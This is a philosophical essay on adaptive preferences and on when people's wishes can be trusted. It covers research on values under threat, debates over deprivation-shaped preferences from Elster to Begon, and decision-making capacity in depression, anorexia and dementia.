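To find out whether a threat changes what people care about, researchers need to ask about values directly, ideally asking the same people before and during the threat. Ella Daniel and her colleagues measured the values of 2,321 Australian adults before the COVID-19 pandemic and again in 2020. On average, the adults came to value security and order more, and novelty and independence less. The shift was larger among people who worried more about the virus.

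This is better evidence of a real change than a poll about policy, because respondents said what mattered to them rather than how likely they were to fall ill. It is still not conclusive, because someone who says during a lockdown that safety matters more to her than it used to may be reporting what is on her mind that month, much as Inglehart's respondents may have named whatever was scarce. Surveying her again once she feels safe would help show whether her values had changed.

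Markku Verkasalo and his colleagues compared groups of young people in Finland surveyed before and after the September 2001 attacks. Those surveyed soon after the attacks rated security as more important than earlier groups had, but later groups rated it about the same as the earliest had. Each survey covered different people, and they all lived far from New York, so the threat to them was slight. Someone closer to the danger might have changed more, or for longer. But if the tenant's values change in a similar way, we should expect her to care about voting roughly as much a few months after her eviction case ends as she did before the notice came.

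## Preferences adapted to long deprivation

The tenant facing eviction at least had an old attachment to voting that could return. Imagine a second tenant who has never voted. Her parents moved from farm to farm for work, and the clerks in each district wrongly refused to register them. Clerks also refused her when she turned eighteen, and she lost interest after a few more attempts. At forty-five, she says in the housing survey that she would give up her vote for a home and lose nothing by it. She is calm when she answers, and she would give the same answer at any time of year.

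On the scale used for the first tenant, she rates a home at 100 with or without a vote, so she would take the bargain unless she were certain of keeping her home anyway. Many philosophers would call this an adaptive preference. They disagree about whether adaptation is a fault in a preference and, if so, what kind.

### The fox and the grapes

The social theorist Jon Elster introduced the term "adaptive preferences" in the early 1980s, using the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster was criticising utilitarians who take people's wants as given. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm once he stops wanting them, even though he stopped only because he couldn't get them.

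Elster thought that adaptive preferences form through a causal process that a person neither chooses nor notices. He contrasted this with character planning, in which someone deliberately changes her own wants. In the fable of the sour grapes, the fox adapts by deciding that the grapes he can't reach are sour. If he instead admitted that they were sweet and taught himself to like the berries on the ground, he would be planning his character. He might end up equally content with berries either way, but Elster held that he would lose some of his autonomy only in the first case.

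But unconscious adjustment is often harmless. In *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, Begon (2015) recounts Martha Nussbaum's example of people who dreamed as children of being the world's best opera singer or basketball player. Most of them lose the wish without deciding to, and nobody thinks this makes their adult ambitions suspect. Deliberate adjustment can also be troubling. The philosopher David Zimmerman worried that Elster couldn't distinguish character planning from self-abnegation, in which someone with very few options consciously gets rid of the desires that make her unhappy. A prisoner serving a life sentence might do this knowing exactly why.

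### Jayamma's wages

The economist Amartya Sen used the idea to criticise policies based on how satisfied people say they are. His best-known example is a 1944 survey in India, taken after the Bengal famine. Only 2.5 per cent of widows described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers, although the widows were more malnourished. A government that relied on these answers would have treated the men first.

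In *Women and Human Development*, Nussbaum describes Jayamma, an Indian woman who worked at a brick kiln. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma's husband spent his earnings on himself while she supported the children and did all the housework. She did not protest or think any of this wrong, because she saw no prospect of change.

We can set out the argument against preference-based theories of welfare as follows:

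1. If a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers, she is badly off only if some of her preferences are frustrated.
2. Jayamma prefers her life as it is, so none of her preferences is frustrated.
3. So on such a theory, Jayamma is not badly off.
4. But Jayamma is badly off.
5. So the theory is false.

Nussbaum is mainly concerned with politics. She rejects what she calls subjective welfarism, the view that all existing preferences count equally when a society chooses its basic principles, because it would make Jayamma's acceptance of unequal pay a reason to keep it. She also rejects platonism, her term for the opposite view that people's wants are irrelevant to what is good for them. In a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, she met severely malnourished women who had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government programme arrived, they had not thought of themselves as malnourished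 or of their conditions as unhealthy. Afterwards they demanded clean water and electricity from the local authorities, and told her, "We are cleaner now." Nussbaum thinks it matters that these women would not choose to go back.

Their approval in hindsight is good evidence that the programme helped them, but it can't show on its own that their new wants are better than their old ones, because the programme set out to change their minds. Nussbaum makes a similar point about educational videos that encouraged poor Indian women to see more options for themselves. If the videos had successfully taught women to hide in the house all day, nobody would call that progress. She concludes that we rely on an independent view of what is good for people when we call a change in preferences an improvement.

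### Whether Jayamma prefers low pay

Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, rejects the second premise. She distinguishes desiring something from preferring it. Jayamma may not desire higher wages, in the sense of longing for them, but she can still prefer them to low ones. If the kiln had offered her the men's rate for the same work, she would presumably have taken it. In that case every payday frustrates one of her preferences, and a preference theory implies that she is badly off.

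It therefore matters which options a person is comparing. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, imagines a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she has too little talent for music and chooses philosophy over law. Her ranking has not changed, so she has not adapted in any interesting sense. Her preference would be adaptive if she persuaded herself that she would choose philosophy even over being a great composer. Similarly, a woman in a polygamous community might prefer being a man's third wife to staying unmarried, but prefer an equal marriage to both. If an official forbids the polygamous marriage and changes nothing else, she loses her best available option.

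Baber's reply seems right about Jayamma, whose acceptance of her pay looks like a constrained choice. It is harder to apply to someone who would turn down the better option. Enoch discusses a woman in a very conservative society who goes hungry so that her husband can eat more than he needs. If she thinks this is how things should be and would refuse an equal share, the second premise is true of her, at least with regard to food. Baber also argues that people who have acquired a taste for bad conditions are typically better off getting what they now want, and that they are usually badly off because they cannot have something else they want.

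The women in Andhra Pradesh are a further complication, because they may never have compared their water with anything better. If nearly every woman who learns about clean water wants it, then learning about it would have led these women to want it too. It is therefore reasonable to treat them as already wanting clean water before the programme, even if they had not yet formed that preference.

A full-information theorist would replace the hungry woman's adapted preference with what she would want under better conditions. In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences*, Lemaire (2020) thinks this is a mistake, whether the better condition is autonomy or anything else. He defends subjectivism, the view that things are good for a person because of her favourable attitudes to them, and argues that it can handle adaptation without ideal conditions. He thinks an adapted person's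 well-being should not be restricted to the fulfilment of her adapted attitudes.

A subjectivist could explain this by pointing to her other wants. The hungry woman also wants to be free of pain, to have the strength to work and to see her sons grow up, and hunger threatens all of these. If her circumstances improved, she might also acquire new wants and be able to fulfil them. This explanation does not rely on the wants of an imaginary autonomous woman who grew up somewhere else and might share few of her attachments. It is less successful if deprivation has reduced nearly all her wants, because she then has few unadapted wants for hunger to frustrate.

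### What might be wrong with adapting

The hungry woman's preference could be admirable in someone else, such as a woman who gives her husband her food out of love in a place where nobody expects it of her. *Consent and the Formation of Preferences* (Blog of the APA, 2026) argues that when a preference is genuine and its content is not troubling in itself, anything that weakens consent based on it must lie in its history. Outside influence alone can't be the problem, since it partly shapes everybody's preferences.

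Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and Adaptive Preferences*, thinks covert influence on a person's preferences undermines her autonomy because she has not decided on them for herself. An influence is covert if the person cannot be aware that it explains her preference. Aesop's fox can't both believe that the grapes are sour and see that he believes this only because he can't reach them. Character planning, in which a person deliberately shapes her own preferences, can avoid the problem even if its methods are hidden. Someone who can't change her own wants might openly decide to hire an expert in covert persuasion to do it for her.

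On Colburn's account, Jayamma's acceptance could be autonomous. She seems to have known that she accepted her wages because they would not change, and knowing this did not make her accept them less. Colburn could still say that her situation was bad, but he would need another reason to discount what she said about it.

Enoch looks for a moral fault in the preference's history. He thinks adapting is often irrational in one respect, because the person changes her preference to avoid the pain of wanting something she can't have, without learning anything new about the thing itself. It is like believing that the number of stars is even because someone has offered money to believe it. But Enoch doesn't think this irrationality makes the preference any less her own. He also rejects the idea that she must be at odds with herself to lack autonomy. The hungry woman may wholeheartedly approve of her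 wish to go hungry, and he thinks this makes her less autonomous, because the oppression has gone deeper.

He proposes that a preference is less than fully autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it in the appropriate way. The loss of autonomy is greater if the injustice was more serious or played a larger part. On this view, the fox's change of mind is autonomous because nobody wronged him. If Aesop had taken grapes that belonged to the fox, and the fox had then stopped wanting them, his change of mind would not be fully autonomous.

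The words "in the appropriate way" are needed because injustice can affect preferences by accident. Enoch imagines someone who is kidnapped and locked for years in a room with a piano. She learns to love playing it, and still does after her release. She would never have played without the kidnapping, but her love of the piano is not a response to the injustice of being locked up. Enoch admits he has no full account of which causal histories count.

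Enoch's proposal also has an odd result if we treat preferences as evidence. Suppose two women have too little food all their lives, one because of drought and the other because her landlord steals from her. They know equally little about eating well and are equally content. If we want to know what each would endorse after informed reflection, the landlord's guilt doesn't seem to make the second woman's preferences less informative. His main concern is consent, where guilt does matter, because the landlord shouldn't be able to defend himself by saying that his victim has stopped complaining.

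Discounting people's consent can also expose them to interference. *When are choices, actions, and consent based on adaptive preferences nonautonomous?* (Pettigrew, 2024) summarises Enoch's view that actions failing Enoch's test lack the usual protection against interference. But Enoch distinguishes living by one's own deep commitments from sovereignty, which is having the final say over one's life. A woman whose preference came from injustice may still have a claim to sovereignty, even if she isn't living by her own deep commitments.

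Serene Khader denies that adaptive preferences are failures of autonomy. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of her 2011 book, she finds some versions of the autonomy view implausible and others unsuited to development work, and thinks some would encourage objectionable ways of changing people's minds. On her account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably change after reflection and exposure to better conditions. Because Khader generally assumes that people want to flourish, she thinks a development worker who suspects such a preference should first guess that something is blocking the woman, and should discuss with her what stands in the way of a life she would consider flourishing.

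Khader's account requires people to agree on what basic flourishing includes, but not to show that the woman is a poor judge of her own life. Agreement is fairly easy to reach about food and much harder about voting or paid work.

Dale Dorsey calls adaptation a red herring. He argues that if the preferences in these cases are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. To see why someone might agree, imagine two women who are both happy without schooling. One lost interest after a school turned her away. The other had a place at the same school and never wanted it. If missing school is bad for the first woman because she misses knowledge and choices, it seems bad for the second for the same reason. If it isn't bad for the second, we need to explain why losing interest should make it bad for the first.

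Dorsey's point is persuasive about what is good for these women, but their histories can still matter as evidence. The second woman had a real chance of going to school and turned it down. The first woman's lack of interest came after she was refused schooling, so it could mean either that school had never suited her or that she had stopped hoping.

### What she wants and what others owe her

Begon argues that people use "adaptive preference" in two senses. A preference is "well-being adaptive" if it is a poor guide to the person's own interests, usually because she formed it irrationally. It is "justice adaptive" if it is a poor guide to what people are entitled to, even though it may be rational and serve her interests in the circumstances. Begon gives examples of each combination.

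| Case | Poor guide to the person's interests? | Poor guide to what people are owed? |
|---|---|---|
| A hostage who has grown attached to her kidnapper and does not want to leave | Yes | Yes |
| The fox who has decided that the grapes are sour | Yes | No |
| A hungry widow who puts her children's food first | No | Yes |
| Someone who wants enough to eat | No | No |

It can be sensible for a widow with too little food to put her children first, because she may care more about them than about herself or expect them to look after her when she is old. But this preference doesn't justify a government giving widowers better healthcare than widows.

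Begon works within the capability approach, which measures justice by what people have real opportunities to do and be. On her view, a preference is justice adaptive if the person formed it without the central opportunities that others in her society can reasonably expect. Someone in the sixteenth century who had what was reasonable to expect at the time did not have a justice adaptive preference, even if she was as unhealthy as the widows of 1944. Begon also allows people to reject an opportunity once they have had it. A nun's wish for a life without comforts would help decide what everyone is owed if she had other options when she chose it, but the same wish from a woman who had never had comforts would not.

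If Nussbaum identified adaptive preferences only by their content, her argument would be circular. Her list of central opportunities is meant to rest partly on agreement between people with reliable preferences, but people's preferences would count as reliable only if they already valued the items on the list. Begon avoids this problem by requiring that people have had these opportunities, whether or not they value them.

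A state can disrespect its citizens without forcing them to do anything. Terlazzo (2014), in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences*, distinguishes two kinds of respect that a state owes its citizens. Primary recognition respect requires letting people live by their own convictions. Nussbaum's approach does this because it offers opportunities that people can decline, so someone with enough food can still fast for religious reasons. Secondary recognition respect requires treating people as authorities on their own good. Terlazzo argues that Nussbaum's approach fails here, because a state that officially declares certain goods essential to a fully human life tells anyone who disagrees that she is wrong about her own good.

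A state can't avoid adopting principles that some of its citizens reject, but Terlazzo thinks it can adopt them without taking a position on what is truly valuable. She contrasts the US Constitution's rule that each state has two senators with the Declaration of Independence's claim that all men are created equal. Citizens can live under the rule as a shared arrangement, but the claim implies that some citizens' moral beliefs are false.

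Begon's distinction partly meets this concern. An official can tell the widow that she may be the best judge of how to share her food, and that other widows' claim to healthcare doesn't depend on how satisfied she is. But he still refuses to let her view count when society decides what everyone is owed. Terlazzo says that respect requires taking a person's idea of the good seriously within her own life and perhaps beyond it. Whether Begon's answer is enough depends on whether respect requires taking her idea of the good seriously in those collective decisions too.

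### Contentment with a disabled life

Non-disabled people often assume that a blind or deaf person who says she would not want to change is making the best of a misfortune, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elizabeth Barnes argues that Nussbaum's approach leads to this mistake. As Begon reports her argument, physical disability involves the lack of a basic good such as bodily health or the use of the senses. On Nussbaum's theory, someone content with a disabled life therefore prefers a worse life, and her preference would be dismissed as adaptive.

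Barnes thinks we should distrust preferences that come from social wrongs or mistreatment, such as an abused wife's wish to stay with her husband. We should trust those that come from facts about who a person is, such as her sex or sexuality, even if these make her life harder. A gay man's life may be harder than if he were straight, but we don't conclude that he is deceiving himself if he is glad to be gay. Barnes puts disability in this second group.

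Begon agrees that most disabled people's preferences should count, but for a different reason. She argues that deaf and blind people do not lack the central opportunities, because using one's senses doesn't require all five. Barnes quotes Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, on the richness of a world she knew by touch. The serious losses usually come from other people, as when a school neglects a deaf child's wider education to teach her to lip-read. Few people value that exclusion. A deaf woman who had never had access to worthwhile work might conclude that nobody needed it. Begon would not let that view settle what others are owed, but she would still count the woman's preference for being deaf.

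Chronic pain and severe paralysis are harder cases for Begon, because no change in society would give people with these conditions everything they lack. She allows that someone with either condition may be rational and right about their own interests. But if such a person claimed that a good life does not require freedom from pain, Begon would still keep freedom from pain on the list of what society owes people.

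Adaptation to disability is a hard test for accounts that fault a preference for the way it arose. People who lose their hearing may come to value silence without noticing the change, but hearing people don't notice how they came to value music either. On Enoch's account, an impairment from birth involves no injustice, so contentment with it can be fully autonomous. But suppose two people who use wheelchairs are equally contented, and one was injured by a rockfall and the other by her employer's negligence. It would be absurd to distrust only the second person's contentment. Enoch could say that her contentment is like the love of the piano, since she is responding to life in a wheelchair and not to her employer's wrong. That seems right, but it relies on the part of his account that he admits is incomplete.

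Being content with a condition is also different from preferring it. Enoch cites Peter Railton for the finding that people with a permanent colostomy, a surgical opening through which waste leaves the body into a bag, are happier than they had expected to be and happier than people whose colostomy is temporary. But they would still prefer to live without one. Their happiness is real, and unlike the fox, they have not persuaded themselves that the alternative is no better. An official would be wrong to infer from their happiness that they didn't want surgery, or from their wish for surgery that they were miserable.

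A deaf woman who says she would turn down hearing even if she had to give up nothing for it is making a stronger claim, and she may be right. If she was born deaf, she has never experienced hearing, but a hearing official who thinks she is deceiving herself has never experienced a lifetime of deafness, and he has also adapted to his own circumstances.

### The tenant who sees no loss

The second tenant has said that she would trade her vote for a home, but most people might do that if the alternative were the street. Before anyone decides whether her preference is adaptive, the interviewer should ask whether she would prefer a home with a vote to the same home without one. If she says that she would quite like to vote, as long as she gave up nothing for it, Baber's reply applies and her preference is an ordinary one. Suppose instead that she says it makes no difference.

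A third tenant gives the same answers. She has lived opposite a polling station since she was eighteen and has always been registered, but she has never wanted to vote. The table shows whether each account gives a reason to discount the tenants' indifference.

| Account | Second tenant, wrongly refused registration | Third tenant, always free to vote |
|---|---|---|
| Content alone, as in Terlazzo's reading of Nussbaum's early work | Yes | Yes |
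| Covert influence (Colburn) | Only if she could not be aware of why she lost interest | The same test applies |
| Injustice in the history (Enoch) | Yes | No |
| Failure to flourish (Khader) | Yes, if flourishing requires a vote and she would probably change her mind | No, if she grew up in good conditions |
| Missing opportunities (Begon) | Yes, as a guide to what citizens are owed | No |
| Adaptation as a red herring (Dorsey) | Not because she adapted | Not because she adapted |
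| Actual attitudes (Lemaire) | No, but her other attitudes count too | No |

The first row depends on the assumption that political participation is on the list of essential goods. Judging by content alone is a problem because it leaves out the third tenant's history. She has had every chance to vote and has declined for twenty-seven years, which seems as good a basis as any for her to judge whether voting matters to her.

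The interviewer may be able to find out whether the second tenant's indifference passes Colburn's test. She might say, "They kept turning me away, so I stopped caring," and still not care. In that case her indifference doesn't depend on anything covert, and on Colburn's account it is her own. Enoch would still consider it less than fully autonomous, because the clerks wronged her and she lost interest in response.

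Begon's answer is the most useful to an official, who can act on it without deciding whether the second tenant is mistaken about her own life. The official can refuse to treat her indifference as a reason for taking the vote away from people without homes, and can make sure that the clerks register her, while leaving her free not to vote.

He still won't know what she values. Unlike the first tenant, she has no voting record to compare with her answer, and she never had a fair chance to find out whether she would care about voting.

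## Wishes expressed in illness and cognitive impairment

Unlike the second tenant, somebody who falls ill usually has a record of what she wanted in better conditions. Her family may know that she always dreaded hospitals, or that she once said she would want doctors to try everything. If she now wants something different, they have to find out whether the decision is still hers to make before they choose between the old wish and the new one.

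### Unwise and unable

Decision-making capacity is the legal and clinical standard for being able to make a particular decision oneself. The law in many Western countries presumes that adults have it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it in deciding, or communicate her choice by any means. Someone who lacks capacity for one decision may still have it for another. A man with dementia, for example, might be able to choose where to live but not how to invest his savings.

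The Act also forbids treating people as incapable merely because they make an unwise decision. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion on religious grounds, understands that he will probably die, and has weighed this against his faith, the surgeon must respect his refusal even if she thinks it foolish.

The legal test for capacity is a much lower standard than the one for a considered value. The tenant facing eviction would almost certainly meet it, since she can follow the housing adviser's explanation and ordinary fear is not usually an impairment of the mind. The law would let her make many bargains that she would reject after a month of calm. A person with capacity has the right to decide, but she can still be a poor judge of what she will want later.

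Weighing is the hardest of the four abilities to assess. Suppose two men refuse a life-saving amputation, and both can repeat the risks accurately. One explains that he has thought about life without the leg and does not want it. The other says that he wants to live and would probably adapt, but that whenever he pictures the operation he can think of nothing else. The second man may be unable to weigh what he knows. An assessor can discover this only by asking about his reasons, and will then find it hard not to judge them. *The values and rules of capacity assessments* (Hass, 2022) argues that assessments cannot rationally exclude judgments of the values behind a patient's decision. If so, the rule about unwise decisions can only limit such judgments.

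### Best interests and best interpretation

When a person lacks capacity, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires others to decide in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, especially anything relevant she wrote while she had capacity. They must also consider the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she could decide. English law therefore uses something like an idealised preference, though only as one consideration among several.

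The Act does not rank past wishes above present ones. If a woman with dementia who has been vegetarian since her teens reaches for the sausages on another resident's plate, her carers must consider both her fifty years of refusing meat and her obvious wish for a sausage now. They must decide for themselves how much each should count.

The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities points to a different standard. In a general comment interpreting Article 12, on equal recognition before the law, the convention's monitoring committee calls on countries to help disabled people make their own decisions (United Nations, 2014). If nobody can determine what a person wants even after significant efforts, others should act on the "best interpretation of will and preferences" instead of judging her best interests. Under this approach, an English judge's finding that a patient would be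 better off in a care home would not justify keeping her there if she clearly wanted to go home.

But the vegetarian's carers would still have to decide what she wants. She may have stopped caring about animals, or she may still care but have forgotten what sausages contain, and both interpretations fit the facts. Skowron (2019), in *Giving substance to 'the best interpretation of will and preferences'*, objects to treating "best interpretation" as if it meant the most accurate one. If the evidence supports both interpretations equally, her carers need some standard besides accuracy to choose between them.

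Governments disagree about whether the convention forbids anyone to decide on another person's behalf. The committee still thinks it does, and in 2025 it recommended that North Korea abolish guardianship and all other substituted decision-making (International Disability Alliance, 2025). This is hard to apply to someone in a coma who has left no instructions. Somebody has to choose her treatment, and calling that choice an interpretation of her wishes doesn't help when there are none to interpret.

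### Depression and the will to live

Depressed patients can often pass the four-part test and still see no point in treatment. Sullivan and Youngner (1994) note that depression can leave a patient's understanding of the medical facts intact while weakening her appreciation of what they mean for her. They also argue that a diagnosis of major depression is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that her decision-making is impaired. Treating the depression and then asking the patient again is one way to find out how far it shapes her wishes.

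In *The effect of depression treatment on elderly patients' preferences*, Ganzini, Lee and colleagues (1994) interviewed older patients with major depression when they entered a psychiatric ward and again when they left. They asked which medical treatments the patients would want in their current health and in two imaginary illnesses. Of the 43 patients who completed the study, 24 had recovered when they left. Most of those who recovered wanted no more treatment than before. Eleven of the 43 (26 per cent) wanted clearly more. At the start of the study, these 11 were more severely depressed and more hopeless than the others, and were more inclined to exaggerate the risks of treatment and underrate its benefits.

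After treatment for depression, 32 of the 43 patients had not changed their minds. Ganzini and colleagues therefore advise that only severely depressed patients put off such decisions until after treatment, especially those who are hopeless or misjudge the risks and benefits.

Studies of milder depression have had conflicting results. In *The effect of recovery from depression on preferences for life-sustaining therapy*, Lee and Ganzini (1994) compared 50 depressed and 50 non-depressed older veterans in hospital, and saw 34 of the depressed and 40 of the non-depressed veterans again within six months. The depressed veterans' preferences did not change significantly on average, whether or not they recovered. But individually they were less consistent than the non-depressed veterans about every treatment except resuscitation.

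Hooper, Vaughan and colleagues (1996), in *Major depression and refusal of life-sustaining medical treatment in the elderly*, found a larger change among 22 Australian patients, most of them moderately depressed. The 18 whose depression eased had wanted an average of 6.4 out of 14 treatments, and afterward wanted 9.6. Most of the increase was for an imaginary illness with a good chance of complete recovery, where the average rose from 4.0 to 6.1 out of seven. For an imaginary illness with an uncertain outlook, it rose from 2.3 to 3.4, which could have been due to chance.

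The two results may differ because the studies used different methods and had different patients. Hooper and colleagues waited about 88 days before asking again, and 82 per cent of their patients were women. Ganzini and colleagues waited about 25 days, and 19 per cent of their patients were women. They also counted an increase only if a patient wanted at least three more treatments on average, so they would have missed smaller changes. But Hooper and colleagues had few patients and no comparison group, so something other than improved mood could have changed the patients' answers.

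The pattern in the Australian study suggests that depression had lowered the patients' expectations more than it had changed their values. Their answers changed most when the outlook was good, which is when pessimism distorts expectations most. The misjudged risks among the 11 patients who changed their minds in the American study fit this explanation. Such patients resemble the tenant who thought her chance of staying housed was 40 per cent, except that accurate figures, like those from a housing adviser, might not be enough to convince them.

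Garrett and colleagues studied more than 2,500 people over 65 with chronic illnesses and found that the depressed patients wanted more treatment than the others, according to MDedge. A doctor who questions only depressed patients' refusals may therefore miss acceptances that are also influenced by their mood.

People who are dying may change their minds much faster. In *Will to live in the terminally ill*, Chochinov, Tataryn and colleagues (1999) asked cancer patients in palliative care to rate their will to live twice a day on a 100-millimetre line. Of 585 patients admitted, 168 were well enough and agreed to take part. The typical change was under 10 millimetres, whether the ratings were 12 hours or 30 days apart. But patients' largest changes averaged 33 millimetres over 12 hours, 49 over a week and 68 over 30 days.

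These figures describe patients whose will to live was steady most of the time but occasionally changed a great deal. The largest changes are less surprising than they look because the average stay was 22 days, so a typical patient supplied about 40 pairs of ratings 12 hours apart, and the biggest of 40 differences will be large even if most are tiny. Still, a doctor who asked a patient only once might have done so on the one evening when her will to live had collapsed. Depression, anxiety, shortness of breath and the patient's general sense of well-being were the best predictors of her rating, and doctors can often relieve some of these.

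Psychiatric News reported that Tataryn and Chochinov later analyzed the Canadian ratings, sorting patients by their overall course. *Total suffering and will to live in persons with life-limiting diseases* (Julião, Antunes and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 107 hospital patients in Portugal and Spain, who gave ratings once a day for up to 30 days.

| Course of the will to live | Canada | Portugal and Spain |
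|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 58% | 54% |
| Moderate throughout | 11% | 17% |
| Low throughout | 3% | 4% |
| Declining | 18% | 22% |
| Growing | 10% | 3% |

The results are close, considering that the studies took place almost thirty years apart. Very few patients had a low will to live throughout, so a patient who says she has lost her will to live has probably felt differently within the past month. But many more patients declined than improved, so waiting will not usually restore it. Julião and colleagues fitted a straight line to each patient's ratings, which can hide a bad week in the middle. Will-to-live ratings are also only loosely related to treatment decisions, since someone can want very much to live and still refuse another round of chemotherapy.

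Treatment choices can shift in a similar way. A 2026 review, *Preferences for life-sustaining treatments and advance directives among heart failure patients*, describes a study by Campos and colleagues (2022) in which patients' preferences changed considerably with their symptoms, emotions and families' influence. The review recommends asking patients about their preferences repeatedly, which seems right even though what families say may sometimes be good advice.

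### Values that seem to come from an illness

Doctors treating depression can often compare a patient's wishes with those she had before she became ill. But anorexia frequently begins in the early teens and lasts for years, so a patient may have formed few adult values free of its influence.

For *Competence to make treatment decisions in anorexia nervosa* (2006), Tan, Hope and colleagues interviewed ten female patients aged 13 to 21 and eight sets of parents, and gave the patients a standard test of competence. The patients could generally reason well enough to pass such tests, but some described an overriding concern with being thin. Gadsby's *Anorexia Nervosa, Body Dissatisfaction, and Problematic Beliefs* quotes one who called it "the most important thing in my life" and far more important than relationships.

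Tan and colleagues concluded that anorexia may compromise competence in ways the usual tests miss, and suggested looking for "pathological values", meaning values that arise from a mental disorder. Their argument is roughly:

1. A person makes a competent decision only if the values behind it are authentically hers.
2. A value that arises from a mental disorder is not authentically hers.
3. Some patients refuse food because of a value that arises from anorexia.
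4. So those refusals may not be competent decisions.

The philosopher Demian Whiting objects that the second premise assumes what it needs to prove. The blog post *Demian Whiting on pathological values* (2009) sets out his reasoning. The dispute is over whether values caused by illness undermine a decision, and saying that they belong to the illness and not to the patient does not settle it. Whiting also thinks the interviews support his side, because the patients understood the treatment and weighed the risks of not eating before reaching a decision, even if they weighed those risks differently than they would have without anorexia.

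Whiting seems right that an origin in illness is not enough to make a value inauthentic. A man who nearly dies of a brain tumour may come to care more about his children than his career, and nobody would call this inauthentic, even if the tumour had also altered his personality. In their reply, *Decision-Making as a Broader Concept*, Tan, Stewart and Hope (2009) say that pathological values might be relevant to capacity, and that they had wanted their interviews to stimulate discussion of what capacity is.

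The blog post suggests a better reason for suspicion. Illness or hypnosis might suddenly give someone a few values that clash with all her others and that she cannot rationally control. A student who loves her friends and longs to be a vet, but gives up both to lose another kilo, might recognise herself in this description. But the clash can disappear as the illness goes on. After ten years, she may have lost touch with her friends, abandoned her studies and built her days around not eating. Her values would then be more consistent than before, because anorexia had removed most of what conflicted with it.

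Patients' own accounts avoid some of the bias that outsiders show when they decide which changes reflect a person's true self. Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010), in *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, interviewed 29 young women who had, or had recently had, anorexia. All thought compulsory treatment was right when it was needed to save a life, and many were grateful in hindsight for having had no choice. Several said that when patients accept a high risk of death, this is usually a result of the disorder and not their true or fixed view. They also described anorexia as part of their identity, which makes it harder to say which view is the true one. Nearly all the women were in treatment, so the study provides little evidence about people who had left treatment and were glad.

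A patient may also refuse food because of a false belief about her body rather than an unusual value. Some patients are already thinner than the size they describe as ideal but still believe that they are too big. Gadsby suggests that their own movements might contribute to this belief. In experiments, people with anorexia turn their shoulders to walk through gaps that they could easily fit through, as if their bodies were wider. If a patient's movements keep giving her this impression, she has some evidence for her belief, though it is misleading. Others can say that she is mistaken by her own standards without criticising her values.

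Other patients want to be thin without valuing it, much as a smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette. English courts have often decided cases on grounds close to this. *Problems of Control* cites the case of a woman known as E, in which the judge found that her fear of gaining weight "overpowers all other thoughts". Someone with such a fear may know all the facts but be unable to use them in making a decision.

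This gives a court a reason to find incapacity that does not depend on where a value came from. But a court can easily infer from a patient's refusal of food alone that fear has overpowered her. In a 2024 case described in the Open Justice Court of Protection Project's *Anorexia and the capacity to make decisions about nutritional intake* (2024), an observer admired the eloquence of a patient called Pam and wondered whether any patient with anorexia could be found to have capacity. *A lived experience response to the proposed diagnosis of terminal anorexia nervosa* reports the criticism that presuming incapacity from the diagnosis is circular.

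Clinicians who assess patients with anorexia individually find many of them capable of making decisions about treatment. *Eating disorders and palliative care specialists require definitional consensus and clinical guidance* cites a study by Elzakkers and colleagues in which clinicians judged that 46 of 70 women with severe anorexia had full mental capacity and 24 had diminished capacity. Psychiatrists asked about the condition in general seem more ready to presume that it impairs capacity. In the survey *Psychiatrists' attitudes towards autonomy, best interests and compulsory treatment in anorexia nervosa*, 72 per cent agreed that having anorexia almost certainly compromised a fictional patient's competence to refuse treatment, even though she could understand the risks.

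Harcarik, Kim and Millum (2024), in *The ability to value*, propose assessing whether a patient can use her values, without judging the values themselves. She must have values, be able to access them, reason with them and act on the result. A student who wants to become a vet but cannot think about it when she sees a plate of food would fail this test, because she cannot access something she cares about. A woman who can think about her other goals and still puts thinness first would apparently pass. This approach protects people with unusual values, but it would also mean accepting some refusals of treatment that end in death.

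A patient's wishes remain relevant after a finding of incapacity. Watkins, in *Northamptonshire Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust V AB [2020] EWCOP 40*, discusses AB, a woman whom the judge called intelligent and articulate. The judge held that she could not make her own decision about tube feeding, but also that forcing it on her would be against her best interests. AB had not wanted it, and her wish carried weight despite her incapacity.

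### Margo

Wishes from before and during an illness are often much easier to tell apart in dementia than they were in AB's case. In 1991 a medical student, Andrew Firlik, described a woman of about 55 called Margo, who had Alzheimer's disease. She said she was enjoying a mystery novel, though she opened it at a different place each day. In an art class she painted much the same picture every time. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

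The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used Margo's case in *Life's Dominion* (1993). Suppose that, while well, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. She now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure. Should her doctors give them?

Dworkin distinguishes experiential interests from critical interests. Experiential interests are in things people enjoy for how they feel, such as a good meal or a game of softball. Critical interests are in what people think makes a life go well, such as being close to their children or doing worthwhile work. A person can miss out on softball without thinking her life a failure, but she would think it a mistake not to care about her children. Antibiotics serve the experiential interests of Margo, a woman with dementia, because she enjoys her days. Dworkin thinks they damage her critical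 interests if she was convinced, before her illness, that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made.

He also asks why we respect people's choices. One answer is that each person knows best what is good for her. On that view, Margo's old document might count for little now, since she wrote it without knowing how content she would be. Dworkin prefers the answer that choosing lets a person shape her life according to her own character and convictions. We let people smoke even though we don't think it is good for them. Margo can no longer shape her life in this way, so her present wishes lack the authority of her earlier decision. Dworkin allows that there may be other reasons to treat her, but he thinks treating her would violate her autonomy.

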